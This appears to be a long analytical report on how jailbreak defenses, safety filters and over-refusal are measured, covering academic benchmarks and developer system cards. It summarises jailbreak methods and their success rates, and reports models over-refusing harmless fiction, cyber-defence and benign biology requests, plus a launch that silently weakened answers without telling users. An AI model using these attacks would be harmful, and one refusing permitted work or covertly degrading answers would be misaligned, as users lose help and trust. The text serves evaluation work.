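A defense that works well on average can fail against one attack family, or even make it more effective. In tests by Mai and colleagues, Self-Reminder cut the average success rate of six attacks on GPT-3.5 from 49% to 16%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which refines a prompt automatically, fell from 96% to 16%. But the rate for prompts that pretend to unlock a privileged mode rose from 32% to 49%. Self-Reminder still improved the worst cell, since the highest success rate fell from 96% to 49%. On GPT-4,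 it made the privileged-mode attack less successful, so the attacks a defense fails against depend partly on the model.

Protection also varies by topic. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen et al., 2025) tested 19 filters on more than 100,000 examples in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. It drew its rules from over 150 published policies and included harmless examples generated on the same topics as the harmful ones. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a filter catches most unsafe examples and most of what it flags is unsafe. On categories from Instagram's rules, the filters averaged 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

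Newer filters can improve on average but get worse in particular categories. Across the 23 Instagram categories, the average score of Meta's LlamaGuard filters rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. However, on examples based on GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, LlamaGuard 2 scored 0.644 and LlamaGuard 4 only 0.060. Someone who upgraded from version 2 to version 4 because of the Instagram average would have lost nearly all of the filter's protection in this area. For this reason, Kang and colleagues recommend reporting common and emerging risks separately.

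They then took unsafe examples that five leading filters had all caught, and added text designed to fool the filters. One filter, LLM Guard, missed 64.5% of the altered examples on average, but the rate ranged from 33% in finance to 99% in code generation and GDPR. LLM Guard had caught all the original examples, so the variation can't come from topics it never covered.

On examples based on the European Union's AI Act, filters also resisted attacks better in the categories the law prohibits outright than in those it regulates less strictly. The researchers suggest that the most serious categories are easier to recognize, or that developers train filters more thoroughly on them. Either explanation would be partly reassuring, because a poor average could come mainly from milder harms.

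But the share of unsafe responses is not a reliable guide to how much they would help an attacker. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese benchmark with 538 plain queries and 8,877 versions disguised by 21 methods. They sent all the queries to four open models and labeled each response as safe, unsafe or disputed. They also recorded whether each unsafe response had medium or high practical value, which they call high actionability. These are the average rates for disguised queries in four of the seven categories.

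| Category | Unsafe responses | Unsafe responses with medium or high practical value |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual and vulgar content | 23.03% | 11.68% |
| Violence and terrorism | 20.87% | 7.71% |
| Risks to minors | 18.58% | 12.12% |
| Illegal activities | 18.27% | 13.28% |

Of the seven categories, illegal activities and risks to minors have the lowest unsafe rates, but their unsafe responses are the most likely to be practically useful. Nearly three quarters of the unsafe responses about illegal activities had medium or high practical value, compared with just over a third of those about violence and terrorism. A developer who prioritized fixes by unsafe rate would therefore address illegal activities last.

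The differences between attack methods were far larger. Forbidding the model to use refusal phrases produced unsafe responses about 6% of the time, while puzzles in which the first characters of separate pieces of text spell out an answer produced them 91% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers used the puzzles only on statements but the ban on refusal phrases on both statements and questions. Still, the gap is so large that the average across methods, between 12% and 30% depending on the model, doesn't describe either attack well.

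### Defenses with a low measured cost

Some defenses stop many attacks without causing many more refusals of harmless requests. ICD, which performed very badly with Llama 2, cut the average success rate of the six attacks on GPT-4 from 34% to 11%, while the refusal rate on the 500 harmless and controversial prompts rose only from 9% to 13%.

The best evidence that training can teach something other than caution comes from Wu and colleagues. They trained small models on 4,000 prompts paired with responses that reason about the consequences of answering. For comparison, they also trained models on safe responses to the same pool of prompts with the reasoning removed. Before this training, Mistral-7B complied with 93% of harmful requests that had been reworded persuasively. This fell to 23% after training with the reasoning and 31% after training without it. The model answered 71% of the harmless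 prompts in XSTest before training, 68% after training with the reasoning, and only 42% after training without it. Since both versions gave similar protection against this attack, that protection did not require the large drop in harmless prompts answered. With Qwen2.5-7B, training with the reasoning lowered compliance with the same attack from 73% to 35% and raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 66% to 71%.

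A defense that causes few refusals on one set of harmless prompts may cause many more on another. In the study by Long and colleagues, combining safety training with demonstrations raised the share of harmful queries that the larger LLaVA-1.5 blocked on MM-SafetyBench from 10% to 56%. The share of harmless queries it answered fell only from 97% to 92%. On MOSSBench, where the harmless queries look suspicious, the same defense cut the share answered from 96% to 70%.

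Each of these over-refusal figures also covers a whole set of prompts, so the refusals could be almost entirely in one topic or form, as in the fiction example. Because XSTest mainly tests wording, a good result there is little evidence that a defense handles stories or role play well.

### Harmless fiction and role play

None of these results isolates refusals of harmless fiction. The closest evidence on request form comes from Yang and colleagues, who also ran seven safety filters on the responses in their benchmark. One filter, PolyGuard (which is separate from the Poly-Guard benchmark), marked between 98.66% and 99.95% of the safe responses to three role-based templates as unsafe. One of these templates tells the model that it has an alter ego with no rules.

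A service that used PolyGuard to block responses would therefore have blocked nearly every safe response in these forms. However, all the underlying queries were risky, so many of the safe responses may have been refusals, and the user loses little when a refusal is blocked. Across all the disguised queries, PolyGuard marked 69% of safe responses as unsafe, so its false alarms extended well beyond role play.

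The nearest figure for harmless prompts is the 54.4% refusal rate in *WildTeaming at Scale*, but it covers harmless prompts in jailbreak form generally, not just fiction. A defense that refuses all fiction is therefore best treated as an illustration of what an average can hide. A tester could check whether a real filter behaves this way, or nearly so, by sending it several hundred harmless stories and role plays, such as practice job interviews, and counting how many it blocks.

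## Which harmless requests do models refuse?

Several research teams have sorted harmless requests into types and reported how often models refuse each type. Together, their benchmarks cover requests that involve alarming words, sensitive topics, role play and professional work, but none covers all four well.

### Harmless questions with dangerous words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 for each of ten types. Each type resembles unsafe requests in a different way. Some questions use a word with two meanings, such as "coke". Others ask for the definition of something dangerous, or ask about violence in a harmless setting such as a video game. "Fictional privacy" questions ask for personal details of invented characters, such as James Bond's social security number. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe questions for contrast, written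 by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

The models in the study are long out of date, but the results are an early example of an overall refusal rate hiding a much higher rate in one category. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 harmless questions (6.4%), but 13 of those 16 were about fictional privacy. It refused 52% of that type and just over 1% of the rest. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions, including 24 of the 25 about violence in harmless settings. Without the system prompt, it refused 14% overall but still 60% of that type.

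Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting". On this account, words such as "killing" rarely appeared in harmless sentences during safety training, so the models learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of harm. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 answered more than 90% of the harmless questions and refused nearly all of the unsafe contrasts, even though the two sets share most of their wording.

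The same paper gives a reason for refusing some harmless fiction. If a model explains how to stage a massacre for a TV show, an attacker may be able to get real instructions by adding "in a novel" to a request. Röttger and colleagues think some over-refusal may be reasonable if it prevents this, and point out that few real users ask about James Bond's social security number. But screenwriters do ask about staging violence, so a developer who accepts the argument still needs a refusal rate for fiction to know how often the model turns them away.

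XSTest is also short and simple, with a single English question for each prompt. The researchers warn that a good score doesn't show a general strength. Cui and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, a leading open model, could answer nearly all of the harmless questions properly.

### Harmless prompts on a large scale

Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench to be larger and harder. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and then turn each into five harmless prompts. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. From the 80,000 prompts that passed, the researchers picked a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

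Refusal rates on the hard subset vary widely by topic. These five models are a selection from the 32 in the study.

| Model | All ten categories | Least refused | Most refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | sexual content, 39.2% | deception, 98.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3% | sexual content, 32.9% | self-harm, 89.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | sexual content, 9.1% | harassment, 63.4% |
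| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 12.7% | hate, 1.4% | privacy, 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.0% | sexual content, 0.0% | self-harm, 17.5% |

The overall rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose these prompts for having drawn refusals. The differences between topics are more informative. Llama 3.1 405B had a very low overall rate, but it refused more than one in six harmless prompts related to self-harm. People who ask about self-harm may be worried about a friend or themselves, so those refusals could matter more than one would expect from the average.

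In OR-Bench's best-known result, Cui and colleagues ranked the 32 models by how many toxic prompts they refused and again by how many harmless ones they refused. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.89. Models that refused a larger share of the toxic prompts usually refused a larger share of the harmless ones too.

Some gains in safety come with more refusals of harmless requests than others. When the researchers added a system prompt that told models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the toxic prompts but only 10% more of the harmless ones.

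One weakness of OR-Bench is that some of its prompts are mislabeled. The three models that voted on which prompts were harmless passed 16% of those that experts had labeled toxic. The researchers calculate that if a tenth of the prompts were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic, and they believe the true figure is lower. At 1.8%, about 1,450 of the benchmark's 80,000 prompts would be toxic, which is more than the number of prompts in the hard subset. Since models tend to refuse toxic prompts, the mislabeled ones are especially likely to have ended up in that subset, where the benchmark counts a correct refusal as a mistake.

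The other weakness of the largest over-refusal benchmark is its lack of fiction. When the researchers first prompted Mixtral to rewrite toxic prompts as harmless ones, it often just moved the crime into a movie. They wanted more variety, so they instructed it not to use fictional framing. A model that refused every request for fiction could therefore still score well on the benchmark.

### Role play and longer conversations

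*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach of XSTest. Its single-message benchmark, XSB, has 340 harmless prompts, which language models drafted and people then filtered and corrected. XSB keeps eight of the XSTest types and adds four: role play, moral dilemmas, strong emotion, and simple tasks such as translating an alarming sentence. In one role-play prompt, the model is a mage who must assassinate someone using dream magic.

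The researchers tested four open models. These are the rates of full refusal.

| Model | Fictional privacy | Role play | Harmless settings | All harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 0% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4% | 8.6% | 4% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 64% | 37.1% | 16% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 48% | 48.6% | 40% | 23.4% |

Fictional privacy and role play make up less than a fifth of the prompts but account for about two thirds of DeepSeek-Coder's full refusals. The same model never refused to define something dangerous and never fully refused to translate an alarming sentence, so alarming words alone did not make it refuse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to tell real situations from imagined ones. This explanation fits the results for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-VL, but DeepSeek-R1 answered all 35 role-play prompts.

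The rates for fictional privacy leave out partial refusals because the two benchmarks score them differently. XSB counts it as a partial refusal when a model says it doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number, while XSTest accepts a reply that the question has no sensible answer.

Yuan and colleagues also built MS-XSB, which tests longer conversations. It has 30 scenarios, such as a game or an ethics course, with 20 prompts in each. Every prompt is harmless within its scenario, but many would be harmful outside it. On average, DeepSeek-R1 complied more than 60% of the time, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of the time.

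Some of these refusals may not be mistakes. The model received the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, it received each new prompt with at most its four latest replies. If those replies didn't mention the game or the course, nothing in its input showed that the request was harmless. Attackers also set up such scenarios, so a fair test would need matched harmful conversations.

### Requests from a real competition

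The prompts in these benchmarks are all artificial, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* uses requests from student teams defending live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as the rest.

The differences between tasks were just as large. System hardening, which means closing off a computer's weak points before anyone can attack them, is almost purely protective, yet models refused 43.8% of requests about it, the highest rate of any task. They refused 34.3% of requests about analyzing malware and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about reading logs. The refusals include answers that gave only generic advice.

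Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or claimed authorization, with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without one. The researchers suggest that such statements may signal that a request is sensitive, or that models may have learned to distrust them because attackers often make the same claims.

Neither comparison uses matched prompts. The researchers sorted real requests by whether they contained certain alarming words, so the two groups probably also differ in what the students wanted, although the paper calls the prompts semantically equivalent. The authorization comparison has the same problem, since students may have mentioned authorization mainly when asking for something sensitive.

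To address this, the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the claim of authorization, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but some of the drop could be chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer the same prompt on a second try.

Models refused 50.0% of prompts that contained both an alarming word and a claim of authorization. This is the paper's most dramatic figure but also its weakest, because it seems to be based on only about ten prompts, a count inferred from the other published rates. The study covers models from 2024, so its rates may not apply to current ones.

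### The same task at three levels of risk

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three matched prompts about protein design. Within each set, the task stays the same and the target protein changes. In one set, for example, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a human receptor in the first prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second, and a bacterial toxin in the third. (Another 2026 paper uses the name *RefusalBench* for a different benchmark.)

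The researchers use fixed rules to sort prompts into three tiers: benign, borderline and dual-use. Benign prompts concern human proteins. Borderline prompts concern organisms that laboratories must handle at the second-highest level of containment, or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Dual-use prompts concern toxins, organisms that need the highest level of containment, or organisms on the US government's list of especially dangerous agents.

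The team sent each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times, and judge models from other companies classified the responses. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

To find out whether the models were refusing the right requests, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = refusal rate on requests the model should refuse − refusal rate on harmless requests

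J is one minus the sum of the two failure rates used earlier, so it is 1 for a model that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that refuses at random. The study's main version of J treats the dual-use prompts as the ones to refuse. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, the highest of the 19 models. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts but also 91.5% of benign ones, so its J is only 0.038.

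| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate, because that rate counts refusing a benign prompt the same as refusing a dual-use one. A perfect model would refuse all of the dual-use prompts and none of the benign ones. Since each tier is a third of the test, such a model would have an overall rate between 33% and 67%, depending on how many borderline prompts it refused, and would rank below a model that refused everything.

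Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more prompts than Opus 4.6, but almost all of the new refusals were of benign prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. J therefore fell from 0.667 to 0.234, although the rise in refusals could be mistaken for an improvement in safety. These figures describe the whole service that users reach through Anthropic's API, not just the model. Nearly all of the refusals by Claude models cited safety policy in much the same way, which Weidener and colleagues think points to standard refusal templates, possibly from a filter.

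### Which requests should a model refuse?

J depends on the debatable assumption that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), another biology benchmark, classifies a request to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin as routine because it resembles work on antivenom. If such requests are routine, some of the refusals that raise a model's J in RefusalBench are over-refusals.

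Weidener and colleagues also calculate J with a different set of requests that models should refuse, consisting of 15 prompts that openly seek to make something more harmful. This changes the ranking considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts but 96.0% of the openly harmful ones, so its J rises from 0.132 to 0.922. GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls from 0.379 to 0.064. The online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses this second version, so it ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro third, while the paper's main version ranks it eighth. Readers can't tell from the label "J" alone which set of prompts was used.

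The benchmark is also limited by its size. Each tier has only 47 prompts, and five responses to one prompt provide less information than responses to five different prompts. The paper's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's benign refusal rate, 27.6% to 39.6%, treats all 235 responses as independent. If the model always responded to a given prompt in the same way, the interval would be roughly 22% to 48%. That is still precise enough to distinguish Grok 4.20's refusal rate from Kimi K2.6's.

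Refusal rates are imprecise for categories with few prompts. The four Claude models refused every benign request to make a protein more stable, but this 100% rate comes from only three prompts. Every prompt concerns protein design, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model refuses a biology student or a nurse. The harmful requests were undisguised, so a high J isn't evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

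### Do other biology benchmarks agree?

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by experts in biology and biosecurity. A model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which include ordinary biology and basic questions about risky subjects. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly Claude models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3%, and Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. Their refusals clustered in the themes closest to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, such as virology and biosafety, so a biologist in another field might never notice them.

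BioTIER and RefusalBench both show that some Claude models refuse an unusual amount of harmless biology, but they differ on which model is best at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In BioTIER's tests from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the high-risk prompts and, based on the range the paper gives for such models, answered at least 86.3% of the harmless ones. That makes its J at least 0.81. Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the high-risk prompts and answered at most 97.8% of the harmless ones, for a J of no more than 0.78. On RefusalBench, Grok is well ahead. Applied Scientific Intelligence found that Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts there, which gives it a J of 0.43 on the dual-use prompts.

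The most likely reason is that the benchmarks use different harmless requests. Those in BioTIER are mostly short and conceptual, while those in RefusalBench ask for detailed designs. A model that readily explains biology but often refuses to help with laboratory projects will look much better on BioTIER than on RefusalBench. A benchmark is therefore more useful for choosing a model when its harmless requests resemble the user's own.

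Results can also go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test in July, Grok 4.20's refusal rate on high-risk prompts had fallen to 68.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. Gemini still answered almost the same share of the harmless prompts.

Developers can use both halves of BioTIER to evaluate new models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts, the second-highest rate among 13 models.

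Wintermute and colleagues tested models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Their 61 routine tasks come from published research. Another 46 tasks contain a hidden hazard, often in an attached file. For example, one is a request for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the sequence in the file shows that it is a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

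Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which means a negative J. The study's design partly explains this poor result. The researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine ones often contain terms such as "pathogen". A filter that reads only the request would do badly on these tasks even if it worked fairly well on ordinary traffic.

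Filters caused most of the refusals. The provider's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts at routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Refusal rates on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.91 across the 16 combinations, close to the figure from OR-Bench, although that figure is a rank correlation. Both results are consistent with systems differing more in how much they refuse than in what they refuse. Gemini's improvement on BioTIER shows that a developer can break this pattern.

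### Cues that recur across benchmarks

Alarming words raise refusal rates in several of these studies, but the rates in *Defensive Refusal Bias* imply that only about one in eight refused prompts contained any of the words on the researchers' list. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored each by the chance that it would rank a random refused prompt above a random answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used only alarming words and claims of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827. Removing a few trigger words from a filter's list would probably not prevent most of these refusals.

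The evidence that topic affects refusals is stronger. RefusalBench keeps the task the same within each set, and the four Claude models' average refusal rate rises from 43.8% for human proteins to 93.1% for the borderline pathogens. The task also matters. For human proteins alone, the same models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. A single rate for "biology" would hide this difference, just as a single rate for "cybersecurity" would hide the difference between requests to read logs and requests to harden a system.

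Limited evidence suggests that models refuse harmless requests framed as fiction. GPT-4 in 2023 and two of the four models in XSB refused about half or more of the questions on fictional privacy, and those two XSB models also often refused role play. These results come from 25 to 35 prompts per type. Newer models may do much better, as DeepSeek-R1 did, but testers can't confirm this with the biology benchmarks because none of them reports a separate rate for harmless fiction.

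Stating a user's role can increase refusals in biology, as it did in the cyber competition. Weidener and colleagues repeated part of their test with a system prompt that described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, while Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro still refused almost nothing. The rise is based on 12 benign prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap, although the paper says they don't. Still, two teams in different fields found that stating a role was associated with more refusals, so testers should send the same harmless requests with and without one.

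## What do developers report, and what did the Claude Fable 5 figures show?

Someone choosing a model is more likely to read its developer's figures than an academic benchmark. Developers publish many of their safety results in a system card or model card, a document released with a new model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ considerably in how finely they break these results down.

### What the cards break down

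The table compares Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026). All three companies have released newer models since (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4), so some of these practices may have changed.

| Card | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One average over 16 policy areas and seven languages; separate rates for three topics; long conversations by risk area | One average over the same areas and languages; separate rates for the same three topics |
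| GPT-6 Astra | Results by safety category; jailbreak results for biology, violence and cybersecurity | One overall chart |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change from Gemini 3.0 Pro | A statement that unjustified refusals remain low |

Anthropic's average refusal rate for harmless requests can hide a much higher rate in one language or policy area. With the system prompt from the consumer website, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of these requests. If the seven languages have equal shares of the prompts, the rate in one language could be as high as 7 × 0.34%, or about 2.4%, with no refusals in the other six. If all 112 combinations of policy area and language have equal shares, the rate in one combination could be as high as 38%. Nothing suggests that the refusals are this concentrated, but the average can't rule it out. Without a system prompt, the average was 0%, so the model refused none of the test prompts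 in any language or policy area.

The three topics with separate rates are child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. The self-harm results can vary widely with the type of test. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.30% of risky single messages, but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of longer conversations. With the website's system prompt, the figure for longer conversations was 94%. The 60% has a margin of error of 14 points either way, so its lead over Mythos 5, which scored 54%, is too small to tell which model is better. Anthropic grades longer conversations with a different rubric for each risk area and warns readers not to compare scores across areas.

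Anthropic gives a margin of error for most of the rates, but says how many prompts it used for only a few. Those few include a test on influence operations, with ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios, and a test of political balance, with 1,350 pairs of prompts. The 0% over-refusal rates have no margin of error, and readers can't calculate one without knowing how many prompts Anthropic used.

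Anthropic gives only its reviewers' impressions of how the form of a request affected these tests. It mentions that academic framing made Mythos 5.1 more willing to speak as an extremist and that Claude Opus 5 was susceptible to fiction and role play. Both remarks are about harmful requests, so a novelist can't learn from them how often either model refuses harmless stories.

Anthropic tests its cybersecurity filters separately and does report a harmless category for them. It sampled real cybersecurity sessions with two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many the filters blocked. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on cyber-related coding tests, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

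OpenAI reports its results on harmful requests by safety category, using difficult conversations based on real use. It chose cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often the model fails in everyday use. For harmless requests, it published one chart that plots each model's helpfulness on legitimate requests against its safety on harmful ones. The chart supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but doesn't show whether the improvement extends to every topic.

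The jailbreak tests are more informative. One uses a fixed set of attacks, and its results have 95% confidence intervals. Half of the attacks come from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show whether the training works against unfamiliar attacks. In another test, the attacker adapts over several turns. When the attacker gets n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran these tests on the model without its production filters, so they measure only one layer of protection.

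OpenAI also announced that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but readers can't tell from a single overall figure which attacks still work. For example, an attack method used in 8% of the requests could have succeeded every time.

Google DeepMind reports safety scores from automated tests as changes from an earlier model. A reader who doesn't know the earlier model's rate can't work out the new one. "Low" unjustified refusals could mean that the model wrongly refuses one request in a thousand or one in thirty.

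An outside benchmark can impose a common format. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in its first full version in December 2024, sorts prompts into 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and defamation. MLCommons grades each system from "poor" to "excellent", overall and for each hazard, mostly by comparing its share of unsafe responses with that of a reference system. A weak result on one hazard is visible even if the overall grade is good. But only unsafe responses count against a system, so a system that refused everything would earn the top grade for every hazard.

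### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with two claims that could lead readers to expect few refusals. According to the launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, so more than 95% involved no fallback. In the system card, Anthropic described "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity.

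The system card's claim almost certainly describes the model without its filters. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists Fable 5's results on the same kind of test and states that it ran the tests without the additional safeguards used in production. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts without a system prompt and 0.59% with the website's system prompt. If the filters had been on and just 1% of the harmless prompts had been about biology, a filter that blocked nearly all biology would have raised the rate without a system prompt to almost 1%.

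Even with the filters on, the test might have missed some of their effects. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request that the filters blocked, so a grader who saw only the answer might not have counted the block as a refusal.

The 5% figure includes the filters, but it is an average over all users' sessions, so it could still be 5% if a filter blocked all of biology, as long as few sessions are about biology.

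One launch restriction would have been even harder to count, because a user who received a deliberately weakened answer would have seen neither a refusal nor a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* pointed out that the system card described measures to limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models. The blogger Simon Willison reported a "huge outcry" because Anthropic did this without notifying the user. Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible by also sending these requests to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time.

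### What outside testers found

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran Fable 5 on its benchmarks at launch. The model ranked first on the company's main index, but Vals AI also noted a high refusal rate on biology and cybersecurity questions (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article about several such tests in the newsletter The Batch, put that rate at nearly 100%.

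Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused and one in which every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

Both results can be true because the index contains little or none of GPQA Diamond. Assume that the index is a weighted average of several tests. Counting refusals as failures can't raise any score, so GPQA's contribution to the fall can't be larger than the whole fall:

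weight of GPQA × 37.62 points ≤ 0.22 points

The weight is therefore at most 0.22 ÷ 37.62, or about 0.6%. Vals AI reported that refusals mainly affected four tests. Three of them (GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU) are academic, while the company focuses on economically useful tasks such as law, finance and programming. A law firm could reasonably rely on the index, but it would badly mislead a biology laboratory.

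The two GPQA scores also imply that Fable 5 refused between 37.62% and 44.44% of the questions. Opus 4.8's correct answers to the refused questions account for the 37.62 points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share. It answered 55.56% correctly, so it can't have refused more than the remaining 44.44%. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, and Anthropic's filters screened for chemistry as well as biology, so chemistry questions may account for many of the refusals.

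### How should a tester score a fallback?

When a request was flagged, Anthropic's apps automatically switched to Opus 4.8, while the API returned a refusal unless the programmer had enabled this fallback. A tester can handle flagged requests in three ways, which produce quite different scores on GPQA Diamond.

| Treatment of refused questions | Score | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers them | 93.18% | The service with the fallback on |
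| They count as failures | 55.56% | The service with the fallback off |
| The tester leaves them out | 89–100% | Fable 5 on the questions its filters allow |

The last score, a range calculated from the possible refusal rates, is the easiest to misuse. If the filters mostly block hard questions, leaving those out makes the model look better than a rival that answered the whole test. A fair comparison would score every model on the questions that Fable 5 answered itself.

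*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Many of the refused tasks were scientific. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without help, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the filters diverted work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. This doesn't show how much the filters lowered the pass rate, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, and nobody outside Anthropic could test Fable 5 on them without filters.

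Other testers published only a combined score. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, found that about 8% of the tasks in its index went to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. It counted those answers in Fable 5's score and ranked Fable 5 first. That score is a sensible measure of what a user with the fallback receives, but it partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

A tester could also mistake the other model's work for Fable 5's. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch between models in a separate log and not in the answer, so a tester had to check the log to know which model had responded.

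Users had a similar problem. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that many people thought Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned in July after an export ban. An outside tester then found that the model was unchanged, but a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) confirms that the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". The company's tests had shown that the model outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon.

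The company argues that harmful and beneficial biology are often hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to prevent. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A capable attacker can present dangerous work as ordinary research, so a filter that allows ordinary research may also allow the attack.

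Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. It expected the broad filter to frustrate legitimate biologists, but judged this less serious than the risk of a catastrophe.

This is a strong argument for the broad filter. A biologist who used Anthropic's apps still got answers from Opus 4.8, previously the company's strongest generally available model, so the launch left few people worse off than a delay would have. But the argument depends on Anthropic's own assessment of the danger, and programmers who hadn't enabled the fallback got no answer.

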